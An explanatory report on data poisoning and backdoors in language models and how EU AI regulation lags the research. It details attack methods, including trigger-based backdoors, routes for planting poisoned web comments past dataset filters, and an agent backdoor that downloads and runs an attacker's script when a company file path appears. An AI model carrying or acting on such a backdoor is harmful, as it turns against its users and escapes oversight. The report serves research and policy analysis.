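# How AI regulation trails research on robustness and data poisoning

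## What robustness, data poisoning and AI regulation mean

Robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep performing when its inputs, its data or its surroundings change. Data poisoning is an attack on robustness in which someone deliberately alters or plants training data so that the trained model behaves incorrectly. AI regulation consists of the laws, technical standards and official checks that governments use to hold the makers of AI systems to certain duties, including robustness.

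The research is much older than the rules. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures of computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. The European Union adopted its Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) in 2024. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls it the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI. Regulatory lag is the delay between a technical finding and an enforceable rule that takes account of it. Not all of the years between 2006 and 2024 count as lag, because attacks on spam filters gave lawmakers little reason to legislate.

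### How a model learns

A model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that a program sets during training. The program runs examples, called the training data, through the model, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a very large number of times. A spam filter, for instance, learns from emails that people have already sorted into "spam" and "not spam", then applies the patterns it found to new mail. Flaws in the examples therefore become flaws in the weights, where an engineer cannot find them simply by reading, as one might find a faulty line of code.

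Developers train large language models in two stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text taken mostly from the web. The text itself supplies the right answer, so no one has to label it. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant, or into an agent that can browse the web or run commands. In the pipeline behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, people wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and then compared rival answers. A separate model learned to predict their preferences, and the language model was trained further to give answers that scored well. Post-training data are scarce but of high quality, unlike the plentiful, poor-quality data used in pretraining.

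This difference affects who can carry out an attack. Anyone who can put a page on the web may reach the pretraining data, according to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), while an attack on a later stage requires access to the developer's pipeline. In practice, the distinction is less strict. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out that developers often buy post-training data from outside contractors, which an attacker could infiltrate. Pretraining data is also usually outside any single organisation's full control. Some public datasets are only lists of links, and an attacker who buys one of the linked domains can replace its content.

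### Where things go wrong, by design or by accident

Problems can arise in a model's training data, its weights or the inputs it receives in use. Each kind of problem may be deliberate or accidental.

A spammer who knows that a filter keeps learning from incoming mail can deliberately corrupt it by sending messages full of ordinary business vocabulary. The filter comes to associate those words with spam and starts to block genuine mail. A model's performance can also drop by accident. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine. The new images look slightly different from those on which the hospital's diagnostic model learned, so the model performs worse. Researchers call this kind of change in the data a distribution shift.

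| Point of disturbance | Deliberate cause | Accidental cause |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A spammer feeds misleading mail to a filter that is still learning | Annotators mislabel examples, or the data leave out part of the population |
| Weights | A supplier hides a malicious behaviour in a model that others download | Rounding the weights to save memory amplifies small errors |
| Inputs | Someone alters a stop sign so that a car's software reads a speed limit | A new X-ray machine produces unfamiliar images |

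The weights get less attention than the other two. Many companies build on models that someone else trained, and they take the weights largely on trust. They also compress the weights, usually by quantization, which stores each one in 8 bits or even 4 instead of 32. The rounding can unintentionally make a model easier to attack. Attackers can also exploit it. Vassilev and colleagues report work showing that a language model can look harmless at full precision and turn harmful after quantization.

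Accidents and attacks are worth distinguishing, even though either can give a patient the wrong diagnosis, because attackers react to defences. A developer who has adapted a model to a new X-ray machine has solved that problem until the next new machine arrives, but one who blocks an attack can expect the attacker to look for a way around the block. The distinction also matters legally. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both, but the AI Act, as Nolte and colleagues read it, uses the term only for unintended causes and puts attacks under "cybersecurity".

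### Measuring robustness

Even researchers do not agree on what robustness means. Tamponi and colleagues quote a technical report that the European standards bodies adopted from their international counterparts, ISO and IEC. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which no real system could do. Other definitions they collect are narrower, such as stable predictions when the input data vary. They propose asking, for any claim of robustness, what is robust and what it is robust to. Resistance to attack is crucial for a self-driving car, but may matter little to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

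The usual measurement is a subtraction. One tests the model on undisturbed data, tests it again on disturbed data, and compares:

loss of performance = performance on undisturbed data − performance on disturbed data

The less a model's performance drops, the more robust it is. But Nolte and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on what "performance" means. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans from an old machine and 1,000 from a new one, and 50 scans in each set show a tumour. On the old machine's scans, it finds 45 of the tumours and raises 20 false alarms, which makes 25 errors and an accuracy of 97.5%. On the new machine's scans, it finds only 25 tumours and raises 20 false alarms, which makes 45 errors and an accuracy of 95.5%. The model looks robust because its accuracy has fallen by only two percentage points, but the share of tumours it finds has fallen from 90% to 50%. A rule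 that requires only robustness lets the provider choose which of these measures to use.

### Poisoning, backdoors and provenance

Attackers who poison training data have different aims. Some want to reduce a model's overall performance, for example by flipping the labels on training examples. Others want the model to get a few chosen cases wrong. Still others want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

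To plant a backdoor, an attacker typically inserts a trigger into some training examples and pairs each with the desired misbehaviour. The model learns this association as it learns any other. In an image, the trigger may be a small square of white pixels in the corner. In text, it may be a word, a sentence or, as *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) notes, a style of writing. Attackers prefer triggers that ordinary users will rarely produce by chance. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests can miss the backdoor. A supplier can also pass on a model whose weights already contain a backdoor.

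Poisoned data are part of the larger problem of unreliable training data, meaning data that are wrong, misleading, unrepresentative or of unknown origin, whether or not anyone meant harm. Developers may be able to trace a flaw they cannot find by testing if they have provenance, a record of where the data came from and what happened to them. Outsiders seldom have even a partial record. Vassilev and colleagues observe that few developers of large general-purpose models publish key details about their data sources.

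### The layers of product regulation

The AI Act follows the plan the EU already used for toys, lifts and medical devices. Earlier European legislation went into great technical detail, which *The Blue Guide*, a European Commission presentation (Deli-Vidács, 2024), calls the "Old Approach". Since 1985 lawmakers have set only "essential requirements" and left the detail to standards. This creates a sequence of four layers, each of which depends on the one before.

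A law states a goal, such as the AI Act's requirement that high-risk AI systems have an "appropriate level" of robustness. High-risk systems are those used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring or credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products. The provider must meet this requirement. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, can do many different tasks and come under separate rules.

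**A technical standard sets out how to meet the goal.** A harmonised standard is a European standard that one of three recognised organisations (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) writes at the European Commission's request, and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC drafts the standards for AI. Commission officials attend its meetings and advise on the law, but do not write the text. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission described standardisation as a private activity, "market driven and consensus-based".

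These privately written documents get their force from the presumption of conformity, under which the law treats anyone who follows a harmonised standard as meeting the requirements it covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that authorities then have to disprove conformity. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that chooses another technical solution loses this advantage. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". *Presumption of conformity*, from the German occupational-safety body KAN, cautions that even a standard cited in the Official Journal may not cover everything necessary.

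EN 18286, a current example, is a standard for quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the AI Act, and Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October 2026 as the date it takes effect as a harmonised standard. A provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity for how the company organises its work, but not for whether its model would withstand poisoned data.

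Providers assess their own AI systems for most uses on the high-risk list, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. A notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to assess products, assesses many regulated products and some biometric systems, notably where the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards. This describes the article before the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended it. A substantial modification of the system requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that continues to learn do not if the provider planned and documented them in advance.

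Market surveillance authorities in each member state enforce the rules. They can investigate products already on sale and order a provider to correct or withdraw them.

A weakness early in this sequence affects the later steps. If the standard on robustness is missing or vague, the provider assesses its own product against the word "appropriate", and the authority has no figure to compare with the provider's.

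### Two kinds of gap

Research and regulation can be mismatched in two ways. The first is that a rule may leave out something that research has established. For example, if a rule required providers to report only accuracy on ordinary test data, a model with a backdoor would pass. Researchers could have warned the rule's drafters about this, and amending the rule would fix it.

A rule may also demand something that nobody yet knows how to demonstrate, such as proof that a model contains no backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues give several reasons why no provider could comply with that requirement. Widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on. Most defences are used because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. Without reliable benchmarks, researchers cannot properly compare the results of different studies. Theorists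 have also described backdoors that are undetectable in principle, though it remains open whether anyone could build them in practice. Better drafting cannot fix this problem. Either the science has to advance, or lawmakers have to replace the requirement with one that somebody can check, such as keeping provenance records or running specified tests.

In closing one gap, the hypothetical drafters opened the other, which is an easy mistake under pressure to respond to the latest finding. Every rule discussed below, European or not, therefore needs to be checked both for established failures it leaves out and for requirements that no provider could show it had met.

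Nolte and colleagues point out that the AI Act already names data poisoning and model poisoning among the attacks that providers must address. They accept that no one can guarantee complete protection, and they read the Act's requirement for appropriate measures as reflecting this. Tamponi and colleagues are more critical of the robustness provisions, which contain no metrics or thresholds and leave providers to guess what is required. But a single figure could hardly suit both hiring software and a medical scanner, and they would keep the law general and put the numbers in more specific standards under it.

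Laws can sometimes reasonably demand more than researchers can yet prove. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its specification, is so expensive that industries such as avionics use it mainly where regulation requires it. Strict legal demands in those industries created a use for a method that already existed but that few would otherwise have paid for. But Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers still had to extend the method to the operations neural networks perform and scale it up to the size of the models now in use.

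## How a small number of poisoned documents changes a model

A poisoning attack on a language model has to succeed at several stages. The attacker publishes text where a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, may pick it up. A developer collects the text and fails to filter it out. The model learns from the text during pretraining and retains what it learned through post-training. If the attacker has planted a backdoor, the trigger must then appear in the model's input during use. The attack fails if any stage fails, so showing that a model learns from poisoned documents does not by itself show a danger to users. Most researchers skip the first two stages by putting poisoned documents directly into their own training data.

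### From small datasets to the web

After the early attacks on worm signatures and spam filters, researchers moved on to image classifiers and then to text. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* surveys work on flipped labels going back to 2012, backdoors with a visual trigger going back to 2017, and backdoors triggered by a sentence or a writing style going back to 2019 and 2021. These attacks all assumed that the attacker had access to the training set. Pretraining on web text raised the question of whether an outsider could also poison the training data, and in 2023 Carlini and colleagues argued that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia.

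*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that the effects of poisoned pretraining data could outlast post-training. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. A simple attack that makes the model produce gibberish persisted even at 0.001%.

Large models seemed safer given percentages like these, because developers train them on more text. For a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 11 billion tokens, far more than an outsider could realistically plant.

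### Getting planted text into a dataset

An attacker who owns no popular website can still write on other people's, in the comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would end up in a pretraining dataset. They used pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web on which many developers draw, and posted nothing on real sites. Instead, they replaced existing comments in the archived pages with their own text, question-and-answer pairs of about 38 words, and ran the pages through the tools behind Dolma 3, an openly documented pretraining dataset. The estimate is a product of three probabilities:

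chance of inclusion = chance that the page has comments × chance that the comment survives text extraction × chance that the page passes the filters

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The filters discard whole pages that look too short, too repetitive, non-English or low-quality, and they let through only 5.5% of the pages with planted comments.

With a 0.13% chance of success per page, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 planted pages into the dataset. By the same figures, only about 6,300 of those pages would have comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

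The estimate probably understates how many attempts an attacker would need. It counts every page with comments as open to new ones, but in the researchers' tally of comment platforms, only about 23% of such pages had a form that required no account. Counting only those pages would more than quadruple the number of attempts. Spam protection would block some comments on those pages too, but it can't be seen in the archived copies. Commercial developers may filter their training data more or less strictly than the makers of Dolma 3.

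The content of the planted text also makes a large difference. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned pages that had passed the filters, plain claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, but gibberish survived in only 1.2%. When they paired harmful answers with a trigger, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents and the trigger in 6.7%. Rewriting therefore removes most of the triggers that backdoors need but leaves most propaganda intact. Propaganda does reach the archives. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl, found material there from a network of pro-Kremlin websites.

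Graf and colleagues also looked at automatically placed advertisements, which anyone can buy, but this route does not work. They found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages, because the content loads only when a browser runs the page's code.

### Why the count can matter more than the percentage

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), by Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, tested the assumption that larger models need proportionally more poison. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half had about 20 tokens of training text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest of these was trained on more than 20 times as much clean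 text as the smallest. The other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion weights, had half or twice as much text per weight. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained three models with each setup.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. To detect this, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, which is high for random words. They had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. By the end of training, 250 poisoned documents had produced an increase of more than 200 at every model size, while 100 were not enough for the attack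 to succeed at any size.

For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016% of the training text

For the 600-million-weight model, the same documents made up 0.0035%, a share more than 20 times as large, yet the attack worked no better. The timing was also similar across sizes. In the charts Anthropic published with its own account of the study, the backdoor in the two largest models begins to appear after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, however much clean text the model has read by then.

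Researchers have not settled why this happens. More clean text might dilute the poison, but larger models also learn from fewer examples, and the two effects may roughly offset each other. Training adjusts a model's weights once per batch of examples, and Souly and colleagues also suspect that the number of adjustments matters. When they put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model had to see more of them in total before the backdoor worked.

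The result also held for attacks that did not produce gibberish. In a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights, the researchers planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. The same was true when they fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an existing assistant, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. On the curve they fitted to those results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so reaching 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Other curves might fit the same points, so the formula may not hold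 beyond these runs.

The number is also constant only if the training settings and the behaviour being taught stay the same. In fine-tuning experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, to a sixteenth. The number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent 161 times to take a hidden harmful action. They never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half the data.

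A percentage is therefore a poor way for a regulator to limit bad training data. A corpus of 260 billion tokens that was 99.999% clean could still contain six times the amount of poisoned text that worked on the 13-billion-weight model.

### The limits of gibberish as evidence

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish largely because it is easy to measure. Anthropic explains that researchers can test for it in a model straight out of pretraining, whereas a backdoor that inserts vulnerable code shows up reliably only after further training for that task. Using gibberish allows a clean comparison between model sizes, but it weakens any conclusion about harm, because an assistant that temporarily writes nonsense does not leak passwords or mislead anyone. Gibberish may also be unusually easy to plant. Earlier researchers found it harder to make a model write vulnerable code or bypass its safety training,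 and Anthropic leaves open whether a near-constant number of documents would be enough for such behaviours, or for models larger than 13 billion weights.

The poisoned documents were also conspicuous because they contained long runs of random tokens, a kind of text that rewriting almost eliminates. They averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain far more text than 250 short blog comments.

The researchers guaranteed that every poisoned document reached the model, which no outsider can do. Anthropic regards getting documents included as the attacker's real difficulty, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could just make that page longer. The experiment is strong evidence about how learning scales, but much weaker evidence that anyone could disable a commercial assistant with 250 web pages.

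### A response that appears nowhere in the data

In the attacks described so far, the poisoned documents contain the trigger, so a developer who suspects a particular trigger can search for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) got models with up to 1.4 billion weights to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither was in the training data. They composed the poisoned text, which made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, so that training on it would push the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret prompt and response.

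The purpose was benign. A dataset's owner could plant such a secret and later query a company's model to find out whether the company had trained on the data. For the largest model, the probability of matching the secret so well by chance was about 1 in 10⁵⁵.

The method still has serious weaknesses as an attack. The poisoned text read as nonsense, and an off-the-shelf quality filter classified every piece of it as low quality. To write it, the researchers had to train their own model and know how the target model splits text into tokens. They also left post-training for later work. But the result does show that a provider can't establish that a model lacks a backdoor by searching its data for the known trigger and finding nothing.

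### A backdoor in an agent

Souly and colleagues left the case of an agent that acts against its user for future work. Xinyan Hu and colleagues studied it in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and executes it. Because the attacker can change the script at any time, a single backdoor could serve almost any purpose.

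Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. The first was a rare string of characters that does not occur in normal text, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a support ticket. The second was a file path containing a company's name. The attacker does not have to plant this trigger, because people at that company type such paths every day. The study used invented paths containing the name "anthropic".

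The researchers gave the agent each request 32 times and counted a success if it issued the harmful command at least once. By this measure, the attack on the 4-billion-weight model succeeded for 92.7% of requests when the trigger was the file path and 10.5% when it was the rare string. On a single attempt, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. The 32-attempt rates are more relevant to an attacker who needs only one success and whose trigger appears in thousands of conversations, while the single-attempt rates are more relevant to the risk a user faces from one request.

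These results came from poisoned documents that looked like technical notes and stated the planted rule in ordinary prose. When the researchers planted sample conversations instead, success with the file path fell to 3.2%. They suggest that prose teaches the model something like a fact, which it can use in many settings, while a sample conversation teaches a pattern of response that later training easily overwrites. Ordinary prose is also harder for developers to filter out.

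### Comparing the doses

The two headline results, taken together, do not support the claim that 250 web pages can take over an agent.

| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | Gibberish after a trigger | Running the attacker's script |
| Largest model | 13 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
| Its training text | 260 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
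| Poisoned documents | 250 | About 500,000 |
| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | 100 million |
| Poisoned share | 0.00016% | 0.1% |
| Stage of the main test | After pretraining | After post-training |

The agent attack used nearly 240 times as many tokens of poison as the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, with both triggers and at several model sizes, and the finished agents never issued the harmful command. But their documents were only about 200 tokens each, so a run with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, is a fairer match for the 420,000 tokens of the gibberish experiment. In that run, the 4-billion-weight agent responded to the rare string in 1.4% of requests within 32 attempts. Two smaller agents that received 2,500 documents built around the file path did not respond at all after post-training.

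The agent experiments also do not confirm that only the number of poisoned documents matters. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, success was 20.8% in a model of 1.7 billion weights trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% in one of 4 billion weights trained on 100 billion. Dilution by clean text would explain the drop, but so might chance, since each figure comes from one training run, and three runs of the larger model at the full dose ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. It is therefore unclear whether rules on harmful actions by agents should address the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus. Even the larger dose, at 0.1% of the corpus, is small by the standards of data quality.

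### What survives post-training

If post-training reliably erased whatever an outsider had planted, the origin of pretraining data would matter much less. The evidence points both ways.

When Souly and colleagues continued to train their German-switching model on clean web text, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had distributed the poison. At first, the model sometimes switched to German after strings that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training largely stopped this, which made the remaining backdoor more precise and harder to notice.

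Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers reduced the attack's success in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 removed the backdoor almost completely from the 6.9-billion-weight model. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar effect for a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Poisoning about 90 examples, or 2% of those that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, and clean preference training then disabled it.

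The agent backdoor worked more often after clean post-training than before it. With the file path as trigger, it succeeded only 30.2% of the time in the 4-billion-weight model before any post-training, because the model did not yet know the format in which an agent receives requests. The success rate rose to 92.0% after the model learned from sample answers, then was 91.3% after preference training on safety data and 92.7% after a last stage that rewarded the model for completing command-line tasks.

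One possible explanation is that post-training removes a backdoor only if it covers the planted behaviour. English answers to German questions contradict a habit of switching to German, and training a model to refuse harmful requests contradicts a habit of complying with them. The agent's safety data, however, contained nothing about company file paths. Earlier work is consistent with this explanation. Souly and colleagues note that the one attack by Zhang and colleagues that mostly failed to persist was aimed at safety training.

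The experiments of Graf and colleagues fit less well. Besides tracing comments, they pretrained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, without a trigger. At a 0.1% dose, their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, preferred the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Post-training on general chat and safety data unrelated to aircraft reduced the difference from 19 percentage points to less than 3. The poison consisted of questions and answers, and the effect of planted conversations barely survived in the agent experiments either. The form of the text may therefore matter as much as its subject, but no one has yet separated their effects.

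The studies also found different effects of model size. The gibberish attack worked about equally well at every size. The agent backdoor became much stronger in larger models, rising from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Larger models lost more of the planted brand preferences in post-training. Hu and colleagues expect the vulnerability to be at least as severe in commercial models, which are far larger than any of these, but the other results give no firm basis for extrapolating in either direction.

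### Triggers and ordinary tests

An attacker who uses a rare string as the trigger has to get it into both the training data and something the agent later reads. Even then, the backdoor evidently worked repeatedly on some requests and never on most. If every request had carried the same 1.8% risk per attempt, more than a third of requests would have had at least one success in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did.

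The file path removes the second hurdle, even if the model has not seen that path before. After the first stage of post-training, the attack succeeded 92.0% of the time with paths that appeared in no poisoned document and 92.2% with paths that did. A company could hardly protect itself by deleting such paths from its employees' requests, because the agent needs them to do its work. Hu and colleagues therefore favour checking an agent's commands before they run.

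Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the harmful command in at most 0.06% of attempts on comparable requests. On general benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. After post-training, the poisoned agents produced exactly the right command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent. An inspector with only these scores could not have told which model was poisoned.

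## Errors, misinformation and seeded content in training data

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted text to produce a chosen failure. Most unreliable training data instead comes from developers copying text by people who made mistakes or were writing for human readers. Some publishers do hope to influence models, but they can do so openly, on their own websites.

### Wrong labels and skewed samples

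A wrong label pushes a model's weights the wrong way during training. Random mistakes do less harm than consistent ones because they push in many directions and tend to cancel out, while correct labels keep pushing in the same direction. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled images to a set of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one, and the model still read more than 90% of the test digits correctly. Consistent mistakes do not cancel out, so if annotators always confuse the same two diseases, the model learns to confuse them too.

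Wrong labels in test data mislead people evaluating a model. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets, and about 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection. A difference of one or two percentage points between two models' scores may therefore be smaller than the error rate of the labels used to score them.

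A dataset can also mislead a model even when every label is correct. If all the photographs of cows show them on grass, a model may learn to recognise grass instead of cows. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, calls such shortcuts "natural Trojans". Nobody planted them, but an attacker who discovers one can use it much like a planted trigger.

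### When governments supply the text

Web text is skewed in a similar way, and the skew varies by language. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, an open family of training datasets filtered from Common Crawl, for pages from state media, including both independent public broadcasters such as the BBC and outlets whose content a government controls. State media made up 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of all Uyghur pages. Government-controlled outlets supplied more than half of those state media pages in Uyghur, or about a tenth of all Uyghur pages.

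The balance between controlled and independent state media can shift without anyone publishing more. Controlled outlets accounted for about 60% of English state-media pages until mid-2024 and 93% a year later. Li and colleagues attribute the jump to publishers blocking web crawlers. Pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold, while those from controlled outlets changed far less. The 93% figure depends on which outlets count as controlled. Li and colleagues applied 2025 classifications to every year, and these had just moved the parent agency of Voice of America into the controlled group. With the 2022 classifications, the final share is 82%.

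Censorship also affects what text is available for training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual European model, explains that Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's, so Russian-language text on subjects such as the war in Ukraine disproportionately gives the official version. The developers therefore filtered their Russian data by topic.

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, another open training dataset, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 24%. They then continued the pretraining of Llama-2-13b, an older Meta model, on documents of this kind. After 6,400 documents, the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were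 more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. These documents came at the end of pretraining, with no later text to dilute them, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in a commercial model.

The evidence on commercial models is indirect. In 75.3% of comparisons, human annotators rated the answer to a question about China as more favourable when the question was in Chinese than when it was in English. Across 37 countries, models also described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. State media could cause this pattern, but so could ordinary people writing cautiously under censorship. The researchers acknowledge in Good Authority that none of their studies alone could prove the claim. According to Tech Policy Press, they suspect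 the pattern is a by-product of training rather than deliberate manipulation, but warn that governments could exploit it.

A model's nationality does not reliably predict such bias. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared models adapted for Russian and Ukrainian. The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when the prompts were in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most firmly.

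### Outdated and machine-made text

Outdated advice stays online alongside the advice that replaced it, and a model trained on both cannot reliably tell which is current. TechSpot points out that even PubMed, the main index of medical research, contains outdated treatments. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested how well models predicted successive monthly versions of the same Wikipedia articles. The version a model predicted best was often much older than its developer's stated cutoff date, partly because new Common Crawl releases contain many old copies of pages. A stated cutoff date is therefore weak evidence that a model's knowledge is up to date.

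Text written by other models causes a different problem. Language models produce common phrasings and facts more often than rare ones, so rare cases become scarcer each time a new model is trained on the previous one's output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of small models, each trained on the output of the last. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits. Keeping 10% of the original human text in each round made the decline much smaller.

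*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that performance stopped deteriorating when each model generation's output was added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. The web is closer to this case, because new text joins old text. This is reassuring, because machine-written text is now common. Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, ran a detector over 900,000 new web pages in April 2025 and found some machine-written text in 74% of them, though such detectors make mistakes. Machine-written text is a more immediate danger when it is false, because models have made plausible falsehoods very easy to write.

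### The medical misinformation experiment

Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University tested how much false training text it takes to make a model's medical answers worse, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 as *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They started with The Pile, an open training dataset, and chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5% of its documents referred to these topics. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing but false articles, replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text on one of the three fields with them, and trained models on the altered dataset. The models gave more harmful answers about the targeted topics, and also about medical topics that the false articles did not cover.

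The researchers then reduced the dose. At the lowest level, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens with misinformation about vaccines:

1,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000,000 = 0.001% of the training text

Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the poisoning took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information. If both figures describe the same models, a clean model would have been wrong in roughly 2% of answers if the increase is in percentage points, or nearly 7% if it is relative, in which case the false articles added little. All 2,000 articles were about vaccines, so they made up far more than 0.001% of the training text on that subject.

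The altered models performed about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the researchers tried. Neither instruction tuning, a form of post-training, nor changes to the prompt repaired them. But checking the answers against a database of established medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content, according to NYU Langone, the university's medical centre.

As in most poisoning experiments, the researchers put the false text directly into the dataset. They also used only one dataset, a limitation that the physician Babatunde Carew stresses. They estimated that the same attack on the largest LLaMA 2 model, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would require 40,000 articles costing less than $100, assuming the share of false text stayed at 0.001%. The gibberish experiments suggest that the number of documents may matter more than their share, in which case far fewer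 articles would be enough. But the share may well matter more for false claims about vaccines, because the training data also contains a large body of accurate text on vaccines, whereas the trigger in the gibberish experiments appeared nowhere else in the data.

The experiment simulated an attack, but a model would learn the same thing from 2,000 blog posts by people who were sincerely mistaken.

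### Propaganda written for machines

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, is the most prominent suspected attempt to influence AI models through published text. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated in early 2025 that the network produced at least 3 million articles a year. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder cites traffic data showing fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites. The nonprofit therefore suspected that the articles were intended for AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Its warning was a forecast that the articles were "poised to flood" language models, and it did not measure any effect on one.

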